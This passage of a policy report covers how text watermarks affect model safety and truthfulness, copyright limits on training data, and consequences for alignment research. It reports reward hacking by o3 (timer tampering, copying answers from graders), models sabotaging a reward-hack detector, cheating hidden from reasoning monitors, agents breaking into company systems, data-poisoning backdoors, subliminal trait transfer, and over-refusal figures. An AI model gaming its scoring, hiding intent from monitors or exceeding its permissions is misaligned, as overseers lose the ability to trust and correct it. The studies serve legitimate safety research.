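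If a watermark or provenance record links a harmful text or action to a particular provider, investigators can ask for the provider's logs, and the provider can look for the fault and correct or withdraw the model. Watermarking therefore improves oversight mostly after something has gone wrong, and only if somebody notices the harm. It doesn't help testers find out before release whether a model has learned the wrong goal.

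### How watermarks change model behaviour

Watermarking changes the probabilities a model learned when developers trained it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. To test the effect, Verma and colleagues compared models' answers with a KGW or Gumbel watermark to their answers without one. Their main experiments used four open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters (Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B). They also tested three larger models, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B, and a series of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

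They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and had another AI model score each answer from 0 to 5. All four main models became less truthful with either watermark, and KGW reduced truthfulness more than Gumbel did. Among the larger models, Mistral-Small-24B became much less truthful, but Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B hardly changed.

The safety tests used 3,819 prompts from collections of harmful requests. With the KGW watermark, some models gave up to 200 more unsafe answers about economic harm, equal to about 5% of the total number of prompts, and up to 75 more about malware. In one case, a user asked how to get a credit card in their dog's name. LLaMA explained that this was very unlikely to work, but with the watermark it began listing the requirements, starting with an identification number for the dog.

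They also used 680 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, to see whether the models refused too much. The results showed two opposite failures:

- **Guard attenuation** makes a model more willing to help but less safe. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests, by 7.0% with KGW and 9.1% with Gumbel, but its unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%.
- **Guard amplification** makes a model refuse too much. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers, but its refusals of harmless requests rose by 14.2% with KGW and 43.5% with Gumbel.

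Watermarking made Phi-3-Mini more likely to refuse prompts of all kinds, not just harmful ones. If the researchers had tested only harmful prompts, they could have concluded that watermarking made the model safer.

Using a larger model did not reliably solve the problem. In the Qwen2.5 series, larger models gave fewer unsafe answers with KGW but more with Gumbel, even though Gumbel is supposed to be distortion-free. Stronger watermarks and higher temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) also did more harm. The main tests used a temperature of 1.0. Many products run at about 0.7, where Verma and colleagues found a smaller but still noticeable effect.

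They think the problem arises because the green and red lists ignore meaning. A word the model needs for a refusal may be red while a word that starts a harmful answer is green. This explains why the watermark disturbs refusals, but not why it makes one model stricter and another more permissive. Their suggestion that some models' safety words are on the red list more often is hard to reconcile with a random split that keeps changing.

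The opening words of the reply may explain this better. The split depends on the last few tokens, and just before a reply begins, those tokens are much the same whatever the user asked. A key could therefore favour the same opening word, such as "Sure" or "Sorry", in every reply, and the opening often determines whether the model refuses. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, the same model could become stricter with one key and more permissive with another, so testing a single key would not be enough.

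### The repair and what it costs

Verma and colleagues propose a simple repair called Alignment Resampling. The model writes two to four watermarked answers to each prompt. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Every candidate has the watermark, so the chosen answer has it too.

With four candidates, all the models tested were about as truthful as before or more so. Unsafe answers became less frequent, often falling below the unmarked model's level, and refusals of harmless requests generally fell too. A second reward model gave similar results, except that Phi-3-Mini with KGW still refused slightly too often. Choosing the most fluent candidate did not work, because unsafe answers can also be fluent.

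The theory predicts that extra candidates soon bring diminishing returns. If the reward scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gain from n candidates is at least

σ√(ln n) / √(π ln 2)

or 0.56σ for two candidates and 0.80σ for four. It takes 16 candidates to reach 1.13σ. The gain has to make up for whatever the watermark took away, so a model with a small loss may need only two.

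Detection barely got worse. With KGW on Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the share of marked texts that the detector missed rose from 6.1% to 7.6% with two candidates, and most other changes were smaller. But these tests used a loose threshold that wrongly flagged between 4% and 10% of unmarked texts, an error rate far too high to base accusations on.

The main drawback of this repair is the extra computing it needs. Generating two candidates takes twice as much computing as generating one, four take four times as much, and the reward model adds a little more. Users may not wait much longer, since the software can write the candidates in parallel, but the provider needs more chips to do this. The watermark alone barely slows generation. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that KGW slowed a model from 1.52 to 1.48 tokens per second. A marking rule should therefore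 have little effect on the pace of frontier development, but one that also led providers to use this repair could noticeably raise their running costs.

The Gumbel watermark would normally produce the same answer every time, leaving no alternatives to choose from, so Verma and colleagues also add a second random draw. With this change, the scheme is no longer distortion-free. In their two-token example, the probability of the more likely token falls from 90% to about 82%.

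The comparison makes the repair look better than it is, because the marked model gets several attempts and the unmarked model only one. Choosing the best of four answers would improve an unmarked model too, so watermarking may still reduce answer quality when both models get the same number of attempts. The repair also depends on the reward model. If it gives higher scores to answers that merely sound right, choosing the highest score will favour those answers, which is a small case of goal misspecification.

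### Later evidence

Two studies from 2026 support part of this picture. Ye and colleagues gave models a passage containing the answer to a question and counted how often a watermark turned a right answer into a wrong one, minus the cases where it did the opposite. They tested six schemes on three open models, with 1,000 questions for each setting. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by the following number of percentage points, depending on how many marked texts the detector could catch at a false-alarm rate of 1%:

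| Watermark | Detector catches 50% | Detector catches 90% | Detector catches 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Gumbel-Max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Numbers and dates were affected most. Some errors occurred when the mark favoured a wrong token, and others built up as earlier changes in wording drew the model's attention away from the passage. Ye and colleagues corrected both by switching the mark off for factual words and raising the model's attention to the evidence. This cut KGW's loss in the middle column from 12.9 points to 0.9 with almost no loss of speed, so the method would take much less computation than generating several answers. But it needs a supplied text in which the software can find the facts.

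Rieff and colleagues tested watermarking on 11 language models and 7 models that also read images. Accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions mostly stayed the same, but the explanations got worse. With a strong version of SynthID, the share of answers in which Phi-4-14B chose the right option but made at least one error in its explanation rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. One model wrote "plutonium channels" instead of "potassium channels" when describing cells. An AI judge rated the explanations, and a doctor who checked a sample of its ratings largely agreed with it on invented terms, but less on misused ones.

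They also tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. When the watermark covered the reasoning as well as the answer, the strongest setting made the output 36% to 69% longer, and the models kept going back over points they had already settled. Marking only the final answer avoided almost all of this damage. The damage also matters for oversight, because a developer who reads a model's reasoning to look for bad intentions needs that reasoning to be clear.

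Neither study tested whether models refuse harmful requests, so neither confirms the two failures that Verma and colleagues describe. Both support the broader finding that a watermark can change the content of a model's output without making it less fluent. *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection* (2026) shows that the effect depends heavily on the watermark's design. On a general knowledge test, some watermarks reduced accuracy by as much as 64.5%, while others, including SynthID, had little effect.

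Commercial watermarks may well affect model behaviour less. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that when Anthropic announced its watermark, experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse. That fits the low losses for SynthID-style marks in the table. But a model can write well and still fail to refuse correctly, and the studies above all used open models, most of them much smaller than a frontier system. The effect of watermarks on the safety behaviour of frontier systems is best treated as unknown.

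### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content. Rather than ban deepfakes, it requires those who use the tools to label them, along with AI-written text on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), dated 10 June, presents a voluntary code with practical steps for meeting these duties. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in July.

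If a company signs the code, regulators will mainly check whether it follows the code, though signing doesn't prove compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, as Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. By 2 February 2027, providers must also have a way to make watermark detection work across different systems.

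The rule also has an effect outside Europe. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* confirms that the company has signed the code. The company marks Claude's text worldwide because it can't reliably limit the marking to Europe, so any side effects on Claude's behaviour would reach users everywhere.

Some of the exemptions matter a great deal for misalignment. Reed Smith lists source code, short outputs and messages between machines among the content that providers need not mark. These exemptions cover much of what an AI agent produces, though they are reasonable in a rule against deception because such content is unlikely to mislead people. Open-source AI systems have to comply, but a model on its own counts as a component and does not, which leaves out many of the open-weight models that people download.

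Under the Commission's guidelines, developers must design an agent to disclose that it is an AI, and on whose behalf it is acting, when it is reasonably likely to deal directly with a person. This could help a person trace a badly behaved agent, but it would not help an operator whose server only exchanges data with the agent.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. The law doesn't cover text. A 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026. Where feasible, the hidden disclosure must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, and the time of creation. The version number would be particularly useful to an investigator, who could then test the model that caused the harm.

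### What a drafter could add

The most useful addition would be a safety test with the watermark on. A developer that tests its model without the watermark but releases it with one has tested a slightly different system. The law could require developers to run the same tests with and without the watermark, using several keys and the watermark strength planned for release, and to report both sets of results. The tests should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, or a model like Phi-3-Mini will appear to have improved.

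A test also needs enough prompts to detect a small change in behaviour. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 5% of harmful prompts and the watermark raises this to 6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance, a developer would need about 8,000 separate prompts with the watermark and 8,000 without. A frontier developer can easily afford to generate 16,000 answers. A test with only a few hundred prompts would probably miss the change.

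Drafters of watermarking rules should also be careful about requiring a very high detection rate. Ye and colleagues found that raising KGW's detection rate from 90% to 98% lowered accuracy by another 9.4 percentage points. Rieff and colleagues found that SynthID did no measurable harm until the detector caught about 90% of marked texts, after which quality fell. A rule that demands 99% detection on every kind of text could force developers to use marks strong enough to degrade their models' output. A safer rule would set a target for long passages and let developers leave hidden reasoning unmarked.

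If only the provider can check for its watermark, outside investigators have to rely on a company that may be at fault. A law could give approved researchers and incident investigators access to detection tools while keeping the keys secret, since anyone with a key could forge or remove the mark. The marking rule has its largest gap for agents, and there investigators would learn much more from a record of which model version ran and which tools it called than from a watermark.

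## Whether copyright limits slow frontier AI or change how it is built

Since 2022, some people worried about misalignment have hoped that copyright limits on training data would slow frontier AI by depriving developers of text. Whether they do depends on how much text developers lose and what they replace it with.

### The case for copyright as a brake

The idea of using copyright to slow AI began as a short proposal in 2022. If faster AI progress leaves less time for safety research, anything that makes models less capable may be worth doing. Language models learn from vast amounts of unlicensed text, so requiring licenses would shrink the supply. Lawsuits are expensive in the United States, but a rich backer could fund artists' suits, just as the investor Peter Thiel funded the lawsuit that bankrupted the website Gawker.

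In 2023, supporters of a fuller plan wanted to fund creators' lawsuits because courts could enforce existing law at once, while a new AI law might take years. They thought the case was especially strong in the European Union. Lobbyists can weaken a bill about AI risk, but a company being sued can only defend itself. A judge also has to decide only whether someone suffered a particular loss, so nobody needs to agree about superintelligence. The supporters hoped these cases would become a model for suits over working conditions, product safety and pollution, much as environmental groups had fought one coal plant after another.

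Other people worried about misalignment raised several objections:

- Copyright is poorly targeted. A lawsuit deals with past harm, but an AI system might become dangerous while still in the laboratory. Royalties could satisfy every author and leave misalignment untouched.
- A lost case can set a precedent that helps the companies.
- Nuisance suits would alienate laboratory staff who sympathise with safety work.
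- Licence fees favour giant companies, and strict rules favour countries with laxer law.
- Courts may be too slow to matter if powerful AI is only a few years away.

### What the courts have decided

Most of the American cases depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Potential damages are high because the law sets them per work. Hwang and Levine (2025), in *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle*, give the range as $750 to $30,000, or up to $150,000 for intentional infringement.

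In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. The same month another judge ruled for Meta, largely because the authors suing it had not produced good evidence of harm to their market. Both judges limited their rulings to the facts of each case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

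Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion and had to destroy the pirated files, but not the models it had trained. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, and the authors' lawyer called the settlement the largest known copyright recovery, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them. In October the two sides told the court they expected the first payments to go out in the week of 23 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026).

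In September 2026, however, the Third Circuit became the first American appeals court to rule on AI training, and it ruled against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had copied 2,243 of Westlaw's summaries of legal points to train a rival search tool. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, stresses that the decision is limited, because Ross's system generated no text and was meant to replace Westlaw. But the court considered the purpose of the training, and it rejected convenience as an excuse: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Lawyers suing chatbot makers will probably quote that line.

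The largest case, which The New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023, is still open, and news publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the US government has told the judge it supports fair use. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side, arguing that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. A ruling along those lines would affect AI search products much more than training.

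Music publishers are also suing Anthropic for $3 billion, as Law360 reported in *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*. A judge has dismissed claims over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs, but the publishers may amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

European courts have also disagreed. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had unlawfully memorised song lyrics.

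These results support some of the objections. The authors' suit against Anthropic won them money, but it also produced a ruling that training is fair use, which other developers now cite. That ruling doesn't bind other courts, which limits the damage to later plaintiffs. The doubts about speed also seem justified, since the Times case has gone nearly three years without a decision on fair use. Nobody seems to have measured whether the suits turned laboratory staff against safety campaigners.

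### What the payments cost

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, it takes in the amount of the $1.5 billion settlement in about eight days. The settlement equals 0.17% of the $895.4 billion the company has committed to spend, mostly on compute and infrastructure.

The settlement was much larger relative to Anthropic's revenue when the company agreed to it. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, less than the settlement. Anthropic could afford it because investors had just put in $13 billion. A developer without such backers might have closed, as Ross did. Ross shut its platform in 2021, five years before it lost the appeal, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. These cases give some support to the objection that copyright suits favour rich companies,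 although two companies are a small sample.

In June 2025, Hwang and Levine called the suits an existential threat to American AI companies and warned that developers might leave for Japan, Singapore or Israel, which have made it easier to train on copyrighted work. Events since then don't support this. Anthropic made the largest payment on record, and its quarterly revenue grew twelvefold. Those who hoped lawsuits would slow development and those who feared they would ruin the industry both assumed that judges would award something near the legal maximum, which would have been $72 billion for 482,000 books.

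The Times case could still be expensive. If the court found infringement of all 10.8 million works, the legal minimum would be $8.1 billion, and damages at Anthropic's rate of $3,000 a work would be $32 billion. But the court could count far fewer works. Even a very large award would mainly take money from the developer. It would reduce the supply of text only if the judge also ordered the company to stop using the articles, or if other developers stopped for fear of being sued.

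### What models can learn from licensed text

Some researchers have trained models on only public-domain and openly licensed text. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of it from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, old books and government documents. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

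The models did about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which used similar amounts of compute and plenty of unlicensed text. They did well on knowledge questions and coding but worse on tests of everyday common sense, probably because the collection leaves out the blogs and forums where people write about hobbies and household jobs.

So at this scale, leaving out unlicensed text did little harm to performance. But Llama 2 came out in 2023, and both new models were far behind Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens. Reaching 2 trillion tokens also required repeating parts of the collection. Common Corpus (2025), a larger collection, has about 2 trillion tokens in many languages, still a small fraction of what Qwen3 used. Nobody has publicly shown that licensed text alone can support a frontier system.

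A less drastic rule would let developers train on the open web, except for pages whose owners have asked not to be crawled. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without such pages. Excluding them barely reduced the models' general knowledge, but excluding major scientific publishers reduced performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. The Swiss model Apertus, released in September 2025 with up to 70 billion parameters, was trained this way on 15 trillion tokens. It did about as well as other models whose makers publish their training data, but did not match frontier models.

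### How large the effective cut is

The effective-cut formula multiplies coverage, the size of the cut and the share that developers fail to replace. Existing figures allow estimates of the first two for copyright, but nobody has measured the third.

If a typical book has 120,000 tokens, the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement contain about 58 billion, or 0.16% of the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's training data. Even seven million books, roughly the size of Anthropic's pirated library including duplicates, would be 2.3%. A similar estimate puts the 10.8 million works in the Times case at less than 0.1%. These shares understate the value of the text, since developers want books and newspapers for their quality, as Anthropic's effort to collect books suggests.

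*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined C4, a widely used collection of web text. Site owners had used machine-readable instructions to bar crawlers from about 5% of its tokens, and from 28% of the tokens in its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

If a full licensing duty left developers with only the 2 trillion tokens of Common Corpus, they would have 94% less training data than the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3. If the duty applied only in the United States, it would cover about 75% of frontier AI development, using the American share of the world's AI supercomputers reported by Hwang and Levine as a rough guide.

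| Rule | Coverage | Size of cut | Effective cut if nothing is replaced | If developers replace 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers lose the 482,000 settled books | 100% | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.02% |
| All developers obey crawling instructions | 100% | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| All developers obey websites' terms | 100% | 45% | 45% | 4.5% |
| American developers must license everything | 75% | 94% | 71% | 7% |

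The 90% in the last column is invented. For books it may well be too low, because Alsup also held that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. At $30 a copy, buying all 482,000 books would cost about $14 million, less than 1% of the settlement. The ruling therefore gave developers a reason to buy books but almost no reason to train without them.

Only the last two rules in the table could take away a large amount of text, and no court has imposed either. On present evidence, copyright has had little or no effect on the pace of frontier AI. A general licensing duty might have a large effect, depending on whether publishers agreed to sell. Hwang and Levine think licensing everything would be impossible in practice, because there are too many owners and no agreed way to value each work.

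A duty that applied only in the United States would also leave Chinese developers free to carry on. Hwang and Levine note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed using Anna's Archive, an online library that includes pirated books, to train one of its models. China's rules on respecting copyright in training data exempt models that aren't available to the public, including those used for research and industry. This supports the objection about countries with laxer law, at least when the rule is strict. The rulings and settlements so far have been too mild to test that objection.

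### A shift towards reinforcement learning

One person who replied to the 2022 proposal suggested that if text became scarce, developers might rely less on imitating people and more on reinforcement learning, which needs much less copyrighted text. This person thought models trained to predict text seemed more benign than agents trained to pursue rewards, so a copyright limit could make AI slower to develop but more dangerous.

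Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a person would have written next, so the model picks up human concepts and habits of explanation, as well as human faults. Reinforcement learning rewards it for answers or actions that get a high score. The developer doesn't have to show the model how to get that score, so it can find methods that no person would have thought of. Some of these are clever solutions, but others are reward hacks, which earn the score without doing the task. If only the result is scored, nothing in the training keeps the model's reasoning readable.

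METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, sometimes by tampering with the timer or copying the answer from the scoring software. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in only 0.7% of attempts. METR suggested that the first set was easier to cheat on because the model could often see exactly how the scoring worked. When METR asked o3 whether its cheating matched what users wanted, it answered that it did not, which makes misunderstanding an unlikely explanation. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in July 2026 went much further in pursuit of the same kind of reward.

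Learning to cheat in training can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to those tricks. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write a program for detecting reward hacks, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The researchers set up the experiment so that the model would learn to cheat, so the 12% is weak evidence of how often this happens by accident. Simply telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. The danger depends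 partly on how developers carry out reinforcement learning, as well as on how much of it they use.

Readable reasoning helps overseers catch misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one model to monitor another for reward hacks. The monitor caught 95% of them when it could read the other model's reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the actions and answers. The researchers then penalised the monitored model for planning to cheat. After enough of this training, it still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning.

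DeepSeek's work is the clearest example of what happens when a model learns to reason without imitating examples. In January 2025 the company described R1-Zero, a pretrained model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For its main release, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) later reported illegible passages in most of the 14 reasoning models studied, although Claude models were an exception. Developers can therefore keep reasoning readable if they accept some loss of performance. A few thousand examples help considerably, and a copyright limit would hardly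 stop developers from writing their own.

These experiments support the claim that more reinforcement learning can make systems harder to align and oversee. The evidence that copyright caused the shift is much weaker. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model trained this way, in September 2024, before any American court had ruled on whether training a generative model was fair use. DeepSeek made the same move despite having used a pirate library. A simpler reason for both companies was that reinforcement learning produced large gains in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Human text was also running out. Hwang and Levine cite a projection by Epoch AI that developers will have used all publicly available human text by some point between 2026 and 2032.

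Scarcer text also wouldn't necessarily increase the use of reinforcement learning. Another participant in the 2022 discussion expected pretraining on text and reinforcement learning to work together, and they now do. R1-Zero could learn from rewards because DeepSeek had already pretrained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens. If a strict licensing duty made pretrained models weaker, reinforcement learning might work less well too. Developers might then put more effort into it to compensate, or they might achieve less with the same effort. The copyright limits now in force probably have almost no effect on training methods, but the effect of a strict licensing duty is unknown.

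### Synthetic data and subliminal learning

Developers who are short of human text can also have a model rephrase web pages, invent exercises or write out solutions, and train a new model on the results. The alignment risk is that the new model may learn more than the content of this text.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tested this with text that seemed to contain nothing worth learning. They told a model, the "teacher", that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list and trained a copy of the original model, the "student", on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Other animals and some trees gave similar results.

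The same thing happened with a more serious trait. The researchers trained a teacher on insecure computer code, which is known to make some models hostile in unrelated conversations. This teacher also wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open-ended questions, and some of those answers endorsed violence. Students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. The trait also passed through worked solutions to school mathematics problems, which are much closer to the synthetic data that developers use. This happened even after the researchers had removed wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned.

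Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ_T. Let J describe how a model's outputs on some set of prompts respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small step towards matching them, its own parameters change by

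Δ_S = αJᵀJΔ_T

where α is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ_S · Δ_T = α‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student either moves towards the teacher or makes no progress in its direction. This is true whatever the prompts are about, which is why training on lists of numbers can pass on the teacher's preference for owls. The result covers only a single small step, so the experiments are still needed to show that the effect lasts over the many steps of real training.

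The argument depends on the shared starting point, and the experiments mostly support this. A trait usually failed to pass between models from different families, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect was also fragile, since paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. But a developer has to suspect a problem before trying to remove it, and anyone reading the training data in these experiments would have seen only numbers.

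Synthetic data can also make alignment easier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%, while documents about AI behaving badly raised it. Developers have more control over text they generate with a model than over text they find on the web, and how they use that control can help or harm alignment.

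As with reinforcement learning, copyright is at most one reason for the shift to synthetic text. Alibaba used its earlier models to write part of Qwen3's training text, including textbooks and exercises, because it wanted more material on mathematics and code than the web offered. Synthetic text is also cheap, and developers can produce it on exactly the subjects where a model is weak. If a stricter copyright rule led developers to use more of it, the alignment risk would depend on which model wrote the text. Using an earlier version of the same model carries the greatest risk of subliminal learning. Using a model from another family largely avoids that risk, but if the model belongs to a competitor, the competitor's terms of service may forbid this.

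## What copyright rules do to alignment research

Copyright limits may barely slow frontier developers, but they affect the people who study AI models. The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to hide their training data, and restrictions on crawling make it harder for universities to collect their own. Licensing requirements could also help, because a developer must find out what text it is using before it can license it.

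### Why companies keep their training data secret

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that developers who fear copyright suits disclose less about their training data, which makes outside safety research harder. Its interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), made the same point. Copyright holders could use a list of the books in a training set to identify possible claims. If a court found that a developer had infringed the copyright in 100,000 books, the legal minimum of $750 per work would come to $75 million.

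Copyright is only one reason for developers' secrecy. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues still report that developers usually say little about their data. They accept that companies may want to protect trade secrets, stay ahead of competitors or keep models secure, but add that withholding this information can also hide the use of unlicensed work. Companies are also reluctant to share their development processes and risk assessments, even though sharing those would not expose them to copyright claims.

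Some companies are vague even about their safety work. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful material out of their pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Most of these details would be of little help to an author suing for copyright infringement, so competition probably explains more of this silence than copyright does. Nobody seems to have measured how much more companies would disclose if copyright law were settled.

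### What researchers need the data for

Alignment researchers want to know where a model's behaviour comes from. Suppose a model resists being shut down. It may have picked this up from stories about rebellious robots, or it may have learned during reinforcement learning that it scores better if it keeps running. A developer would fix the problem differently in each case. Researchers can investigate by training similar models with and without the suspect text, or by estimating which training examples contributed most to an answer, but they need the training data for either method.

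Alignment researchers also need to check whether test questions have leaked into the training data. Suppose a safety test has 1,000 questions, and 300 of them were in the training data along with their correct answers. A model that gets all 300 right and half of the others will score 65%, although it would score only 50% on new questions. Researchers who can't see the training data may mistake memorised answers for good behaviour.

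Attackers can also plant text in a model's training data. As few as 250 malicious documents can be enough to make the model misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. Testers are unlikely to guess the phrase, so searching the data may be their best chance of finding the problem.

### Who loses when websites close

Site owners can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Longpre and colleagues examined about 14,000 web domains and found that restrictions rose sharply in the year from 2023 to 2024, until they covered 28% of the text from C4's most important sources. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes further barriers added since May 2024, including software meant to identify and block crawlers. Site owners added these partly because they did not trust AI companies to obey robots.txt.

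According to the same report, less well-funded organisations are likely to suffer most, since large companies can pay for licences or build crawlers that get past the barriers. Under the effective-cut formula, if a large developer replaces 90% of that 28%, it loses 2.8% of the text. A university that can replace only 10% loses 25%, nine times as much. These replacement shares are invented, but a university that obeys robots.txt and has no money for licences may not be able to replace even 10%.

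The damage to alignment research is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because most alignment researchers study models someone else trained. Those who pretrain their own models often use a shared dataset. O'Brien and colleagues took 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a public collection of web text, and so did Tice and colleagues for *Alignment Pretraining*. Tice and colleagues credit open-source groups with sparing them from scraping the web themselves, and think their paper would not have existed otherwise.

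A shared collection remains useful after websites block new crawlers, but it goes out of date. Researchers studying how models learn from recent writing about AI agents would need recent pages. Rights holders could also demand that hosts take these collections down, which would harm outside researchers more than it would harm a developer with its own copy.

Copyright exceptions give alignment researchers some help. The 2025 report lists fair use in the United States, an exception for text and data mining in the European Union, and provisions in Japan, Israel and Singapore. EU law gives research organisations a particularly strong right to copy, for scientific research, works they can lawfully access, and rights holders cannot opt out. But while an exception lets researchers make their own copies, it does not oblige a website to let a crawler in or a publisher to supply a usable file, and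 it gives researchers no right to see what a company has copied.

In *Between Copyright and Computer Science*, Desai and Riedl (2024) argue that American researchers should be free to train on any web page that is not behind a paywall, even if robots.txt or the site's terms forbid it. They are stricter about books, because they do not think fair use excuses copying from a pirate library. This stricter position could leave universities worse off than companies, because a frontier developer can easily afford the roughly $14 million needed to buy the books in the Anthropic settlement, while a university laboratory cannot.

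One proposed solution is a secure collection of books, perhaps run by libraries that already hold scans. Researchers would send in a model to be trained on the books, which would never leave the collection, and authors would receive a share of the fees. This would give alignment researchers legal access to good text, but it would not show them what text a frontier developer had used for training.

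### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer that must license its training text has to know where each document came from and be able to remove any it is not allowed to use. It could use the same records and software to remove text for safety reasons, and there is good evidence that such filtering can work.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to make open-weight models that know little about biological weapons. Developers normally let a model learn this knowledge and then train it to withhold it, but anyone who downloads the model can undo that with a little more training. The researchers instead tried to keep the model from learning it at all. For ethical reasons, they used as a stand-in biology knowledge that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself.

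Their filter had two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms that another AI model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed immediately. A small language model then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. This second stage took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped it and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was over 8% of the total.

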